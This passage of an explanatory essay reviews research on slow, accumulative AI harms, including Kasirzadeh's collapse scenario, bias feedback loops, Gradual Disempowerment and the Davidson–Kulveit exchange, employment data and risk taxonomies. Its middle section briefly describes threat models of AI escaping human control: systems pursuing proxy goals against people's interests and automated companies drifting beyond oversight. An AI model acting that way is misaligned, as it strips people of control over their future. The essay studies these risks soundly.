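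She distinguishes this path from the paperclip machine's in three ways. The trouble starts with local disruptions caused by many AI systems, rather than with the single superintelligence of the decisive hypothesis. It spreads selectively, through particular clusters of connected systems, whereas a superintelligence could reach everything quickly. It also develops gradually, as interacting disruptions reduce resilience, while a superintelligence would accelerate from the start because each resource it acquired would help it acquire more and nothing would hold it back.

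The accumulative hypothesis includes a trigger, so the cyberattack does not contradict it. But Kasirzadeh also says that once systems are fragile enough, a modest disturbance could set off the collapse, and a coordinated attack on the power grids of three continents is a large one. It might be a catastrophe even for a society with excellent courts, honest newspapers and full employment.

Judging how much accumulated harm contributes to the collapse would require comparing Kasirzadeh's scenario with two others, one in which the same attack hits a healthy society and one in which the society of 2040 is not attacked. If the healthy society would recover within a year and the fragile one never would, accumulated harm would have turned a disaster into a collapse. This is plausible because distrust and rivalry obstruct the repairs in her story. Without the attack, the society of 2040 might continue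 for decades, unequal and unfree, and never collapse. But Kasirzadeh describes only one course of events, so readers have to make these comparisons themselves.

Kasirzadeh partly answers this by presenting the attack as the culmination of years of escalating cybersecurity threats. On that reading, the same process produces both the weakness and the trigger. But someone still has to launch the attack, so it is also a case of misuse. Some of the background conditions are also large harms themselves. Losing 40% of jobs would be a world crisis even if nothing followed from it, and an engineered pathogen might be one too. The scenario therefore makes a good case that accumulated harm could contribute to a collapse, but a much weaker case that it would be enough to cause one.

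### Recovery and prediction

One objection Kasirzadeh considers is that past collapses of civilisations, though significant, led neither to extinction nor to unrecoverable decline. She replies that those civilisations were far less connected than today's. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide, so a modern collapse could be global, unlike earlier ones.

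This answers only half of the objection. Connections explain why trouble would spread, but an existential catastrophe also has to be permanent. The pandemic reached every continent, and economies recovered from it. Power was also restored after the 2003 electrical grid failures in North America and Europe, which Kasirzadeh cites as an example of how failures spread. A global collapse could be harder to reverse, because no unaffected region would be left to send help. But Kasirzadeh would still need to show that survivors could not rebuild even over centuries.

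The other objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to use. If nobody can track how thousands of small disruptions interact, the model cannot help anyone assess or reduce the risk. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage, because the world is complex and the paperclip story leaves most of that complexity out. Acknowledging it would help researchers design monitoring that measures compounding effects and looks for early signs of instability. She also proposes computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis, and wants a network of bodies to watch different sectors and share what they find.

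Kasirzadeh's reply gives a reason to start research, but it does not yet provide a usable model. She acknowledges that researchers still need ways to identify critical disruptions, map the feedback between them and calculate how small risks combine. She concludes that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be true, but it is partly because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of either.

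Monitoring would be difficult even if it aimed only to detect harm, not to predict collapse. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use "accumulative" for risks that develop through repeated use of AI, whether or not they lead to collapse. A gradual change in someone's willingness to consider other views leaves no record that can be copied and inspected, unlike a dangerous answer from a chatbot. Causes are also hard to separate. If a person becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because of the isolation.

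Li and colleagues add that researchers have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period of study, and that an average can hide a group that is doing badly. They don't take these difficulties as evidence for or against the risk, so they ask for long-term studies with careful comparisons.

### From biased models to civil unrest

A year before Kasirzadeh's paper, Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023) tried in *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* to connect biased AI, a familiar near-term harm, with the collapse of society. Their argument does not require a cyberattack.

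Suppose a court uses an AI system to help decide sentences, and the system is biased against one group. Members of that group spend longer in prison and find it harder to return to ordinary life, so more of them may reoffend. Developers then train the next version of the system on the new offences, and it rates the group as even more dangerous. Similar loops could operate in hiring, lending and healthcare, and they could reinforce one another, since poor health makes it harder to hold a job.

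Bohdal and colleagues describe this with a toy model in which bias compounds like interest on a debt. Each new generation of AI multiplies the existing bias by a factor, β. At a β of 1.1, bias would be about 2.6 times its original level after ten generations. At 1 it would stay the same, and at 0.9 it would fall to about a third.

Bohdal and colleagues expect β to be above 1 because studies have found that models can make more biased decisions than the data they learned from. But those studies do not establish that the same increase happens every time developers train a new model on the results of the last one. The growth also cannot continue indefinitely, since a bank can refuse at most all of a group's applications, and β may change once people notice the problem. Bohdal and colleagues themselves call for a "science of iterative bias amplification", which suggests that little was known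 about the loop.

On this view, people who repeatedly lose out because of biased AI may protest, and institutions may be unable to respond because they have built their work around the AI system or lack the staff to replace it. Some protesters may turn to violence. Other pressures, especially climate change, could make the situation worse. Bohdal and colleagues point to Syria, where researchers think a severe drought contributed to the 2011 uprising and the long civil war that followed. If biased AI and climate change strained many countries at the same time, they argue, widespread civil wars could endanger civilisation.

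Syria supports the claim that several pressures together can break a country, though AI bias was not one of them. One civil war is also far short of the end of civilisation. Although Bohdal and colleagues argue that accumulated harms could end in collapse, they conclude that researchers and institutions can avoid the severe risks if they take care.

The argument can also start from harms other than bias. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses Kasirzadeh's hypothesis to argue that less widely shared prosperity, damage to learning and unequal access to AI could fuel polarisation and eventually lead to catastrophe. It compares the destabilising effects to those of the industrial revolution. This comparison both supports and weakens the argument, because industrialisation caused enormous disruption but the societies that went through it survived.

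These arguments give a stronger reason to group slow harms together than the fact that they are all gradual. If biased lending makes people distrust courts, and distrust makes it harder to regulate lending, researchers have good reason to study lending bias and distrust together. But the argument from bias also counts against creating a new category, because fairness researchers already work on making models less biased, which would weaken the loop at its source.

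### Societies that cope less well

Slow social harms could increase existential risk even if they never caused a collapse. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls a situation an *existential risk factor* if it may not itself threaten humanity's future but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one. War between great powers is the usual example, because it might not end civilisation itself but could give governments reasons to build and use weapons that would.

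*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies this idea to AI that exists now or will exist soon. The paper traces how AI can change the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, as well as what people know and believe.

Pandemics are their clearest case. Quarantine, masks and vaccination all depend on public cooperation, and people cooperate less if they distrust the authorities or believe false stories about vaccines. Social media companies use AI to choose what their users see, and much of the misinformation about COVID-19 circulated on their platforms. AI can therefore make a pandemic worse even if it played no part in creating the virus.

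Suppose there is a 10% chance of an exceptionally dangerous pandemic this century, and a 1% chance that a high-trust society would fail to recover from it. The overall risk is 0.1%. If lower trust raised the chance of failure to 3%, the overall risk would be 0.3%. In this invented example, the loss of trust triples the risk without making a pandemic more likely. The risk can also grow gradually as trust falls, without trust having to cross a threshold.

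Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe similar connections to other dangers. Polarised voters may elect representatives who refuse to compromise, which makes it harder to pass laws against any serious danger. Disinformation can delay action on climate change. An AI arms race could raise the chance of nuclear war, draw money and attention away from other problems, and tempt developers to cut corners on safety, which would also increase alignment risk. They expect little effect on natural dangers such as asteroids, except that society would be less able to respond to them.

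One of their cases is more than a risk factor. AI surveillance could help a repressive government hold power indefinitely, and under Ord's definition a permanent worldwide regime of this kind would itself be an existential catastrophe. This could happen without any collapse, because the institutions of repression would still be working.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen map these links and find that tensions between states affect five of the six sources of existential risk they consider, more than any other effect of AI does. They warn that conclusions from the map are "speculative at best", because it shows which things are connected but not how strongly. They also leave out AI's possible benefits, such as helping scientists develop vaccines or governments detect outbreaks, so the map cannot show whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall.

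This weaker claim is easier to defend and test than Kasirzadeh's. Researchers can compare how high-trust and low-trust places dealt with the same epidemic, though they would still have to show that AI caused some of the difference in trust. However, the claim gives less reason to treat slow erosion as a separate category, because poverty, corruption and bad government are also risk factors that can leave a society less able to cope.

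### Surviving AI, and knowing it

Kasirzadeh's idea also affects arguments about how humanity might survive AI. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might avoid destruction, all of which would have to fail for AI to destroy it. Technical obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban the research needed to get there. If AI did become that powerful, people might align it with human values, or they might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

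In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics objects that this model assumes decisive risks. If AI harms people by weakening the systems they depend on, a technical limit on AI's power does not make them safe, because fairly weak AI could do the damage once governments, banks and armies all relied on it.

The difference could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four ways to survive has an even chance of failing once those before it have failed. The chance of destruction is then one in sixteen, or about 6%. Now suppose that if AI progress stalls, existing systems still have a one in ten chance of slowly causing a collapse. Progress stalls in half of all cases, so this adds five percentage points and raises the total to about 11%.

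Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that their model covers very long periods. If weak AI led to extinction over hundreds of years, it would have been powerful enough to destroy humanity, so they would not count the case as a technical plateau. This keeps the model consistent, but it makes a plateau much harder to recognise. People who saw that AI had stopped improving could not conclude that they were safe unless they knew what existing systems would do over the following centuries.

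Vredenburgh also doubts that accidents would provide enough warning. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to persuade governments to ban dangerous AI, much as accidents at nuclear power stations turned people against nuclear energy. But a system that is losing resilience may keep absorbing shocks until shortly before it fails. In Vredenburgh's example, banks held less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation, and a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Small failures therefore did not lead to stricter rules, and by the time the danger was obvious, the whole system was fragile.

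Banking in some ways illustrates accumulation better than MISTER does, because weakness inside the system explains most of the damage. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop comparable tests of how vulnerable social systems are to AI. For example, a city might check whether its hospitals and benefit offices could manage for a week without their AI systems. But financial crises, too, have been recoverable, so the analogy supports the idea of hidden fragility more than that of permanent collapse.

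Her last argument concerns the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough chance of causing very serious harm. Suppose each new use of AI adds a 0.01% chance of disaster, and the principle forbids anything above 1%. No single use comes close to the limit, and each may bring real benefits, so a government that judges them one at a time will approve them all. After a thousand approvals, the combined chance of disaster is about 9.5%. The principle does not specify whether to judge uses separately or together, and politicians who think in the short term will tend to judge them separately.

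Cappelen and colleagues answer that an ideal decision-maker would also consider how each approval makes later ones more likely, since AI becomes harder to remove as people come to depend on it. The principle would require a ban once the total crossed the limit, which in the invented example happens at about the hundredth approval. A real government would not know the 0.01% figure, and so could not tell the hundredth approval from the fiftieth. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this is a serious political difficulty, and add that a ban in Europe alone would achieve little while the United States and China continued.

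## The view that people could lose influence without any AI takeover

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in power cuts, riots and war, but people could also lose control of their future while the economy kept growing. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, argues that AI could take over so much human work that the economy, culture and the state would no longer need people, and would slowly stop serving them. No AI system would have to seize power or disobey its operator. The paper argues that the loss could be permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe even if nothing collapsed.

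### The argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* sets out the argument in six claims. With the role of competition made explicit, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Societies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies, governments and armies cannot function without people's work, thought and consent.
2. AI could come to do most of this work and thinking better or more cheaply than people.
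3. Companies and states that keep people in roles AI could fill will lose ground to those that do not.
4. The economy, culture and the state will therefore all need people less, and as each becomes less responsive to people, it will be harder to use it to correct the other two.
5. So people could permanently lose influence over all three, even if every AI system does what its operator asks.

The first premise contains the most unusual idea, which is that people influence a society not only by voting and shopping but also because others need them. A government that lets its workers starve soon runs short of food and taxes, and a ruler who wants to fire on a crowd has to find soldiers willing to do it. Kulveit and his co-authors think people underestimate this second kind of influence because no society has ever existed without it.

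Suppose a country raises $100 billion a year in tax, including $80 billion from wages. Over twenty years, AI comes to do most jobs. Wage taxes fall to $10 billion, but taxes on the profits of AI companies bring in $190 billion. The government now has twice as much money, and elections still take place on schedule.

At the start, a month-long general strike would have stopped the trains and cost the treasury almost $7 billion, or about 7% of a year's revenue. Twenty years later, the trains would keep running and the strike would cost less than $1 billion, or about 0.4%. But if three companies of equal size earned all the AI profits, any one of them could remove nearly a third of the government's revenue by moving abroad, so ministers would have good reason to listen to the companies before the strikers.

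*Rentier states*, whose governments live largely on income from a resource such as oil, are a partial precedent. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses them to show how a state that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes may care less about what those citizens want. Resource income need not corrupt a state, since Norway grew rich on oil and is still a democracy. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, and it still needs its people to work, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state hardly needed its people at all.

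### Economy, culture and the state

People influence the economy as workers and as customers. The citizens in the example have mostly lost their influence as workers, though they can still spend whatever the government pays them. But if AI companies spend much more than households do, and their money goes to data centres and power stations, businesses will increasingly produce what AI companies want. Land and electricity could become too expensive for ordinary people even as total output rises.

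Competition makes this hard to stop. A company whose managers check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide. Countries face a similar problem. Suppose the government in the example collects $190 billion by taxing $475 billion of AI profits at 40%. If a neighbour offers a rate of 15% and the government matches it to keep the companies, its revenue from them falls to about $71 billion. Its total revenue is then lower than before AI arrived, and the payments to citizens are an obvious thing to cut.

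Culture has so far depended on people to create it and pass it on. This has limited it, because beliefs that ruin or kill their followers tend to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote most of the news and songs and provided much of people's company, ideas could spread even if they helped no one live well. In the example, propaganda for lower taxes on AI could appear without anyone ordering it. News services might let AI produce whatever holds readers' attention and attracts advertisers, the largest of which would be AI companies.

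The state could change in a similar way. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes politicians who formally make the decisions but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. People might come to see human judgement as a delay or a security risk. Citizens would still have the vote, but election results depend on officials and soldiers obeying the winner and refusing to obey a loser who stays in office. If AI did their work, that check would disappear unless someone deliberately built a replacement.

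Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. People usually rely on the state to correct the economy, and on journalists and public opinion to correct the state. But in the example, AI companies can spend some of their profits lobbying for a lower tax rate. A government that depends on those companies may hesitate to regulate the news services they fund. And a public that gets its news from those services may come to believe that human officials are too slow to be worth keeping, which gives the government a popular reason to automate further.

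*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both this account and Kasirzadeh's. It argues that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress, which organised resistance might disrupt.

Parts of the argument are older than *Gradual Disempowerment*, which discusses them as precursors. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described humanity "going out with a whimper" as AI became very good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as fewer reported crimes, at the expense of what people care about, such as less actual crime. In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and gradually escape human control, a story he later developed with Stuart Russell. Christiano's story depends on AI systems that pursue somewhat wrong goals, while Critch's depends more on how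 companies interact, which is closer to the view that obedient AI could still leave people without influence.

### Owning the machines

The AI researcher Tom Davidson thinks the argument shows less than its proponents claim. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he presents as very rough notes, he points out that if AI does all the work, the income goes to the AI's owners, who will be people. They could use AI to invest their money well. Even if the law allowed AI systems to earn wages, it would be so easy to run more of them that competition might push those wages down to the cost of the computers. If it didn't, governments could tax the wages at more than 50%.

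Davidson expects economic power to become very concentrated, and he agrees that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they didn't need. But he doubts that most people losing influence would lead to everyone losing it. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If AI were aligned, they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and make a deal to prevent their own loss of power. He guesses that a future in which aligned AI leaves all humans powerless is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

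He also suggests a way for ordinary people to keep a share. The state could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. In one example, the government might pay $5,000 a year into an account for each citizen, at a cost of $50 billion. If citizens reinvested everything for twenty years at a 5% return, each would have about $165,000, which would provide roughly $8,000 a year from then on. They would no longer need the government to approve their income every year.

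Kulveit replied in a comment on the essay that property rights exist only while a state enforces them, so both ownership and taxation make people more dependent on the state. Davidson asked how this differed from the present, since savings and investments already depend on the state. Another commenter, answering on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. This difference is real, because the citizens in the example would have no wages to fall back on if a future government seized their accounts, and they could not pressure it by striking.

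The same commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so a broad range of investments might not give them much of the new wealth. Another participant observed that these legal limits would restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The limits would therefore help the few investors who have access get ahead of everyone else, as Davidson expects.

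Kulveit also doubts that formal ownership guarantees control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the name of the King, who has very little say in how the government spends it. Someone else in the discussion objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne when he tried to defy Parliament. The history of monarchy therefore supports only half of Kulveit's case. It shows that a title can outlast the power attached to it, but also that the people who lost that power often noticed and fought.

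On culture, Davidson argues that people with money would still decide what to watch and read, and that seeing others become addicted to AI products and do badly would teach people to avoid the same mistake. Kulveit replies that culture also shapes the tastes behind those choices. Anonymous social media accounts, run by people with almost no money, can already influence what a billionaire believes. Davidson's argument is stronger for harms that are easy to see, such as addiction, than for gradual changes in what people value, because people would judge those changes by their new standards.

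### What it means for AI to be aligned

Davidson regards gradual disempowerment as a useful way of thinking about misalignment and concentrated power, but not as an important risk of its own. Whether he is right depends partly on what "aligned" means. Kulveit means AI that does roughly what its developers want and approve of, and that handles conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. He thinks people could still lose control with such AI. He accepts that the argument would fail if alignment meant that AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought.

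The tax ministry example shows why the definition matters. If the ministry's AI serves it as an institution, the AI may advise whatever keeps the ministry well funded, which now means pleasing the AI companies. Successive ministers would approve advice that none of them fully understood. If the AI instead served one minister personally, she would have far more power than her predecessors, and Kulveit expects other officials and citizens to resist this.

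Davidson asks why ministers would not notice the problem and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, one of which is to protect its people. Kulveit's example of the King doesn't answer these questions, because no monarch had a truthful adviser of superhuman intelligence. But such an adviser would help only if leaders asked it the right questions and wanted to act on the answers. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggests that some leaders would knowingly let AI have everything eventually in return for a century of wealth and power first. Others would then feel pressure to make the same bargain to keep up. Davidson thinks this scenario reintroduces misalignment, since a leader with properly aligned AI could hand over to a system that continued to represent human interests.

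Kulveit complains more generally that such exchanges resemble a shell game. When he warns that people will lose economic power, critics reply that the state will redistribute the money. When he warns that the state will care less about its citizens, they reply that democratic culture will hold it to account, and when he doubts culture, they point to the economy or the law. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but he thinks the economy, the state and culture would all weaken for the same reason, so none could be relied on to make up for the others.

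Davidson asks why the three systems, which start out fairly healthy, would not instead keep one another healthy. Nothing in the argument rules this out. In the example, much would depend on timing. If voters demanded investment accounts after five years, when most revenue still came from wages, the government would have to take them seriously, and the accounts would later help citizens defend their other interests. After twenty years, voters would have little leverage. This weakens Davidson's suggestion that society can leave the problem until it begins to appear, because people would have the least power to solve it when it was most obvious.

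The argument is therefore more convincing about most people than about everyone. It plausibly explains how a large majority could lose influence without a coup, and Davidson grants that this route to concentrated power differs from a deliberate seizure. To show that presidents and chief executives would lose influence too, its proponents would have to explain why these leaders could neither control their AI systems nor cooperate with one another.

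### Whether displacement has begun

Gradual disempowerment requires AI to replace people on a very large scale, and payroll data show nothing like that so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers 3.5 to 5 million workers at American firms that use ADP for payroll. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

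Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by how far language models could automate their tasks. Employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The same gap was 15% in data to July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

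Employment of young people fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people used it mainly to assist their own work.

These losses are small compared with those in the tax example. Young workers made up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of their jobs were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. An 11% fall in those jobs is therefore at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, before counting growth elsewhere, and wage taxes would hardly change. But the way the jobs disappeared matters to the argument, because graduates whom nobody hires have no employer to strike against.

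Economists also disagree about whether AI caused the fall. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap hardly changes when they adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates peaked.

Remote work is a stronger rival explanation. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, so a fall in junior hiring that seems to come from AI could come from remote work. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they estimated the two effects together, the remote work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable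 from zero. They call it "premature" to conclude that AI is replacing junior workers.

The timing of the hiring decline supports them. Built In's *Remote Work May Be a Bigger Threat to New Grads Than AI* reports from their data that entry-level hiring was 29% lower in 2023–2025 than in 2017–2019, while senior hiring rose by more than 5%. But as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out, the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. Separate Federal Reserve research, which Fortune (2026) also covered, suggests remote work could explain as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic.

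Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation using Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. The results for workers aged 22 to 25, which compare employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, come from firms that ADP's records cover continuously since 2018:

| What the estimate adjusts for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Interest rates | 17.8 points |
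| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, not statistically significant |

Remote work explains little of the gap in these data, but education explains about half. The education result is hard to interpret. Something else may have reduced demand for graduates, in which case AI accounts for less of the gap. But AI may be especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, and then adjusting for education would hide part of its effect.

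The two studies also measure different things. One tracks the number of people employed, while the other looks mainly at how many new hires and advertised jobs are junior. AI and remote work could both be causes. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into routine tasks that AI could then do more easily. If so, it would make little sense to divide the effect into separate shares for AI and remote work.

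Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in their summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they cannot yet give a definite answer about the cause. They note that some differences between exposed and less exposed jobs appeared before generative AI was widespread, and that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, says other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain. But those effects began in 2022, so they raise the same question about timing.

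Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would have made it harder for some young people to start a career, which is a much smaller effect than making most people unnecessary. The data also can't refute a prediction about much more capable AI. If the prediction is right, the gap should eventually spread to experienced workers, and wages should make up a falling share of national income.

### The difference from present-day erosion

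The erosion that worries Smuha, Hartzog and Silbey can happen without AI that can do most of what people do. A court can start issuing rulings that nobody understands while the state still depends on litigants for taxes, soldiers and votes. Those litigants can protest, and the government has reason to respond, although it may do so slowly or badly. Gradual disempowerment becomes serious when that reason disappears, which requires the more capable AI.

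Someone can therefore accept one claim and reject the other. Falling trust in newspapers would not show that AI could replace the workforce, and a country could have honest newspapers and excellent courts when its government stopped needing wage taxes. The two processes might still be connected, because people with weak courts and poor information would find it harder to secure a lasting share of AI profits before they lost the power to demand one.

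Unlike Smuha's examples of societal harm, gradual disempowerment has a single cause behind the changes in the economy, culture and the state. But that cause would need its own measures. Economists could track how much government revenue comes from wages and how many essential services would stop if their staff walked out, but they couldn't tell from either figure whether a court had stopped giving reasons people could follow.

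## The view that no separate category is needed

Someone can believe that AI will damage courts, newspapers and working life over decades and still see no use for a new category of harm. Some researchers think the existing lists of AI risks already cover the damage. Others expect societies to adapt to AI as they did to electricity. Others want to deal first with the risk of extinction or with the harm AI is doing to people now.

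### Where existing lists put slow harms

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. They wanted to reduce confusion over terms such as "privacy", which refers to a model leaking its training data in one framework and to freedom from government surveillance in another. They also hope to discourage people from writing new taxonomies of familiar problems. More than three-quarters of the documents already discussed socioeconomic or environmental harms, so anyone who proposes a separate category for slow societal harms has to explain what the existing categories leave out.

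Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reviewed the evidence for governments, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from the widespread use of very capable AI across society and the economy. Both works have a place for the main slow harms:

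| Harm | Slattery and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of shared reality | Misinformation | Malicious use (manipulation) and systemic risks (human autonomy) |
| Over-reliance on AI | Human-computer interaction | Systemic risks (human autonomy) |
| Lost autonomy | Human-computer interaction | Systemic risks (human autonomy) |
| Inequality | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Systemic risks (labour market) |

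This is a good argument against a new heading if a list is mainly a way to avoid forgetting things. Slattery and colleagues recommend their 24 subdomains as a checklist for companies reviewing a product, and a company that worked through all of them would come across every harm in the table.

A checklist is less useful for showing how harms affect one another. Suppose a town's newspaper loses its readers to AI summaries and closes. The council then starts using AI to assess housing claims, and its staff stop checking the results. The system turns away families it should house, but no reporter is left to discover this. An analyst could file the newspaper's closure under socioeconomic harm, the staff's failure to check results under human-computer interaction, and the wrong decisions under system failures. These entries would be accurate, but none would show that the council's mistakes lasted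 for years because the newspaper had closed. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their repository could not capture interactions between risks, or how likely and severe the risks are.

Their second taxonomy sorts risks by cause, according to whether people or AI caused the harm, whether they intended it, and whether it happened before or after deployment. It has a different difficulty with slow erosion, because a harm that appears on a system's first day and one that takes thirty years both count as "post-deployment". Slattery and colleagues also found some descriptions too broad to code by cause, such as "damage to political and economic institutions".

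Bengio and colleagues suggest that individual losses of autonomy could build up across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold, but they list this as a gap in the evidence and call such possibilities "highly speculative". The writing group was familiar with the idea, since it included Kasirzadeh and Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. The headings may still mislead, because manipulation appears under malicious use even though the group notes that products designed to hold people's attention can reinforce harmful beliefs without anyone intending it.

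These problems can be fixed without a category defined by slowness. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) has a category for the erosion of democratic processes and public trust, which is defined by what is harmed rather than how quickly. It also warns that connected risks may amplify one another. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026), by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues including Bengio, treats failures of social and political institutions as a subject of their own. Slattery and colleagues could add links between the entries in their database. But someone would first have to find out which links are real, and supporters of a separate category want much the same research.

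### Time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI is less exceptional than most of this debate assumes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society as other powerful technologies have, through people and organisations that decide how to use it. "Normal" does not mean unimportant here, since they count even electricity and the internet as normal.

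*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a technology from its innovation and diffusion. In a legal example from a Jotwell review, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Diffusion takes longest because organisations have to change their procedures and satisfy regulators. Narayanan's slides on the paper give the timescale for AI's transformative effects as "over decades".

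In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They point out that air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. They also distinguish having access to AI from relying on it. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

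Bengio and colleagues describe adoption as rapid, though uneven. By their figures, 30% of American workers used general-purpose AI in December 2024, and 46% did by mid-2025. The two accounts are compatible, because a worker who asks a chatbot to tidy her emails counts as a user even if her employer has changed nothing. But some kinds of slow erosion may start long before the employer changes anything, as staff lose practice at writing or stop asking colleagues for advice.

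Narayanan and Kapoor take slow harms seriously. In their original essay, they list the erosion of social trust, the decline of the free press, growing inequality and democratic backsliding, and argue that such risks matter far more than catastrophic ones if AI is normal technology. But they don't think these harms need a new kind of policy. Social effects are hard to predict from the technology itself because they depend on how people respond to it. Chatbots that worsened people's delusions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025.

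They therefore recommend building resilience rather than trying to predict and prevent every harm. In the original essay they emphasised resilience against potential catastrophes, and in the guide they concede that they should have been clearer about its role in dealing with diffuse risks.

The journalist Derek Thompson challenged the argument in *Is artificial intelligence normal?* (2026). He accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the labour market but thought AI's dangers could justify extraordinary government action. They developed the argument in their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), using the history of cybersecurity. The internet let malicious programs spread between computers and cause billions of dollars of damage. The response was to pay people who reported flaws, improve browsers and operating systems,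 and test and patch software more thoroughly, without restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this was a painful period, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that resilience requires many public bodies to work together, which the American government does badly.

That weakness is a bigger problem for slow erosion than for cyberattacks. When a shopping site goes down, its owners notice and have a strong reason to fix it. Nothing similar happens when officials gradually stop questioning a computer's advice. The legislatures, regulators and newspapers that would need to notice may themselves be weakening. Slow diffusion gives a society time to adapt only if the society discovers the damage while it can still respond.

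*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI diffuses slowly in safety-critical areas but argues that it might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. If so, the methods people used to adapt to cars and electricity might not work again, even if the transition is slow.

### Panics and real declines

Past alarms about new technology are another reason for doubt. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes recurring fears about novels, radio and smartphones. She cites a 1941 study in which more than half of the children were judged to be severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films.

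In Orben's account, public worry leads politicians to ask researchers for answers. Researchers have no general theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start almost from nothing. By the time they have useful evidence, people are worrying about something newer. Concern about AI chatbots could easily follow the same course.

Orben's main complaint is that research keeps starting over, and she doesn't conclude that every such worry is false. Her complaint counts against a category that covers AI alone, but it is also a reason to study the slow social effects of technology continuously, with measures that outlast any one device. A category for that work would include social media and television as well as AI.

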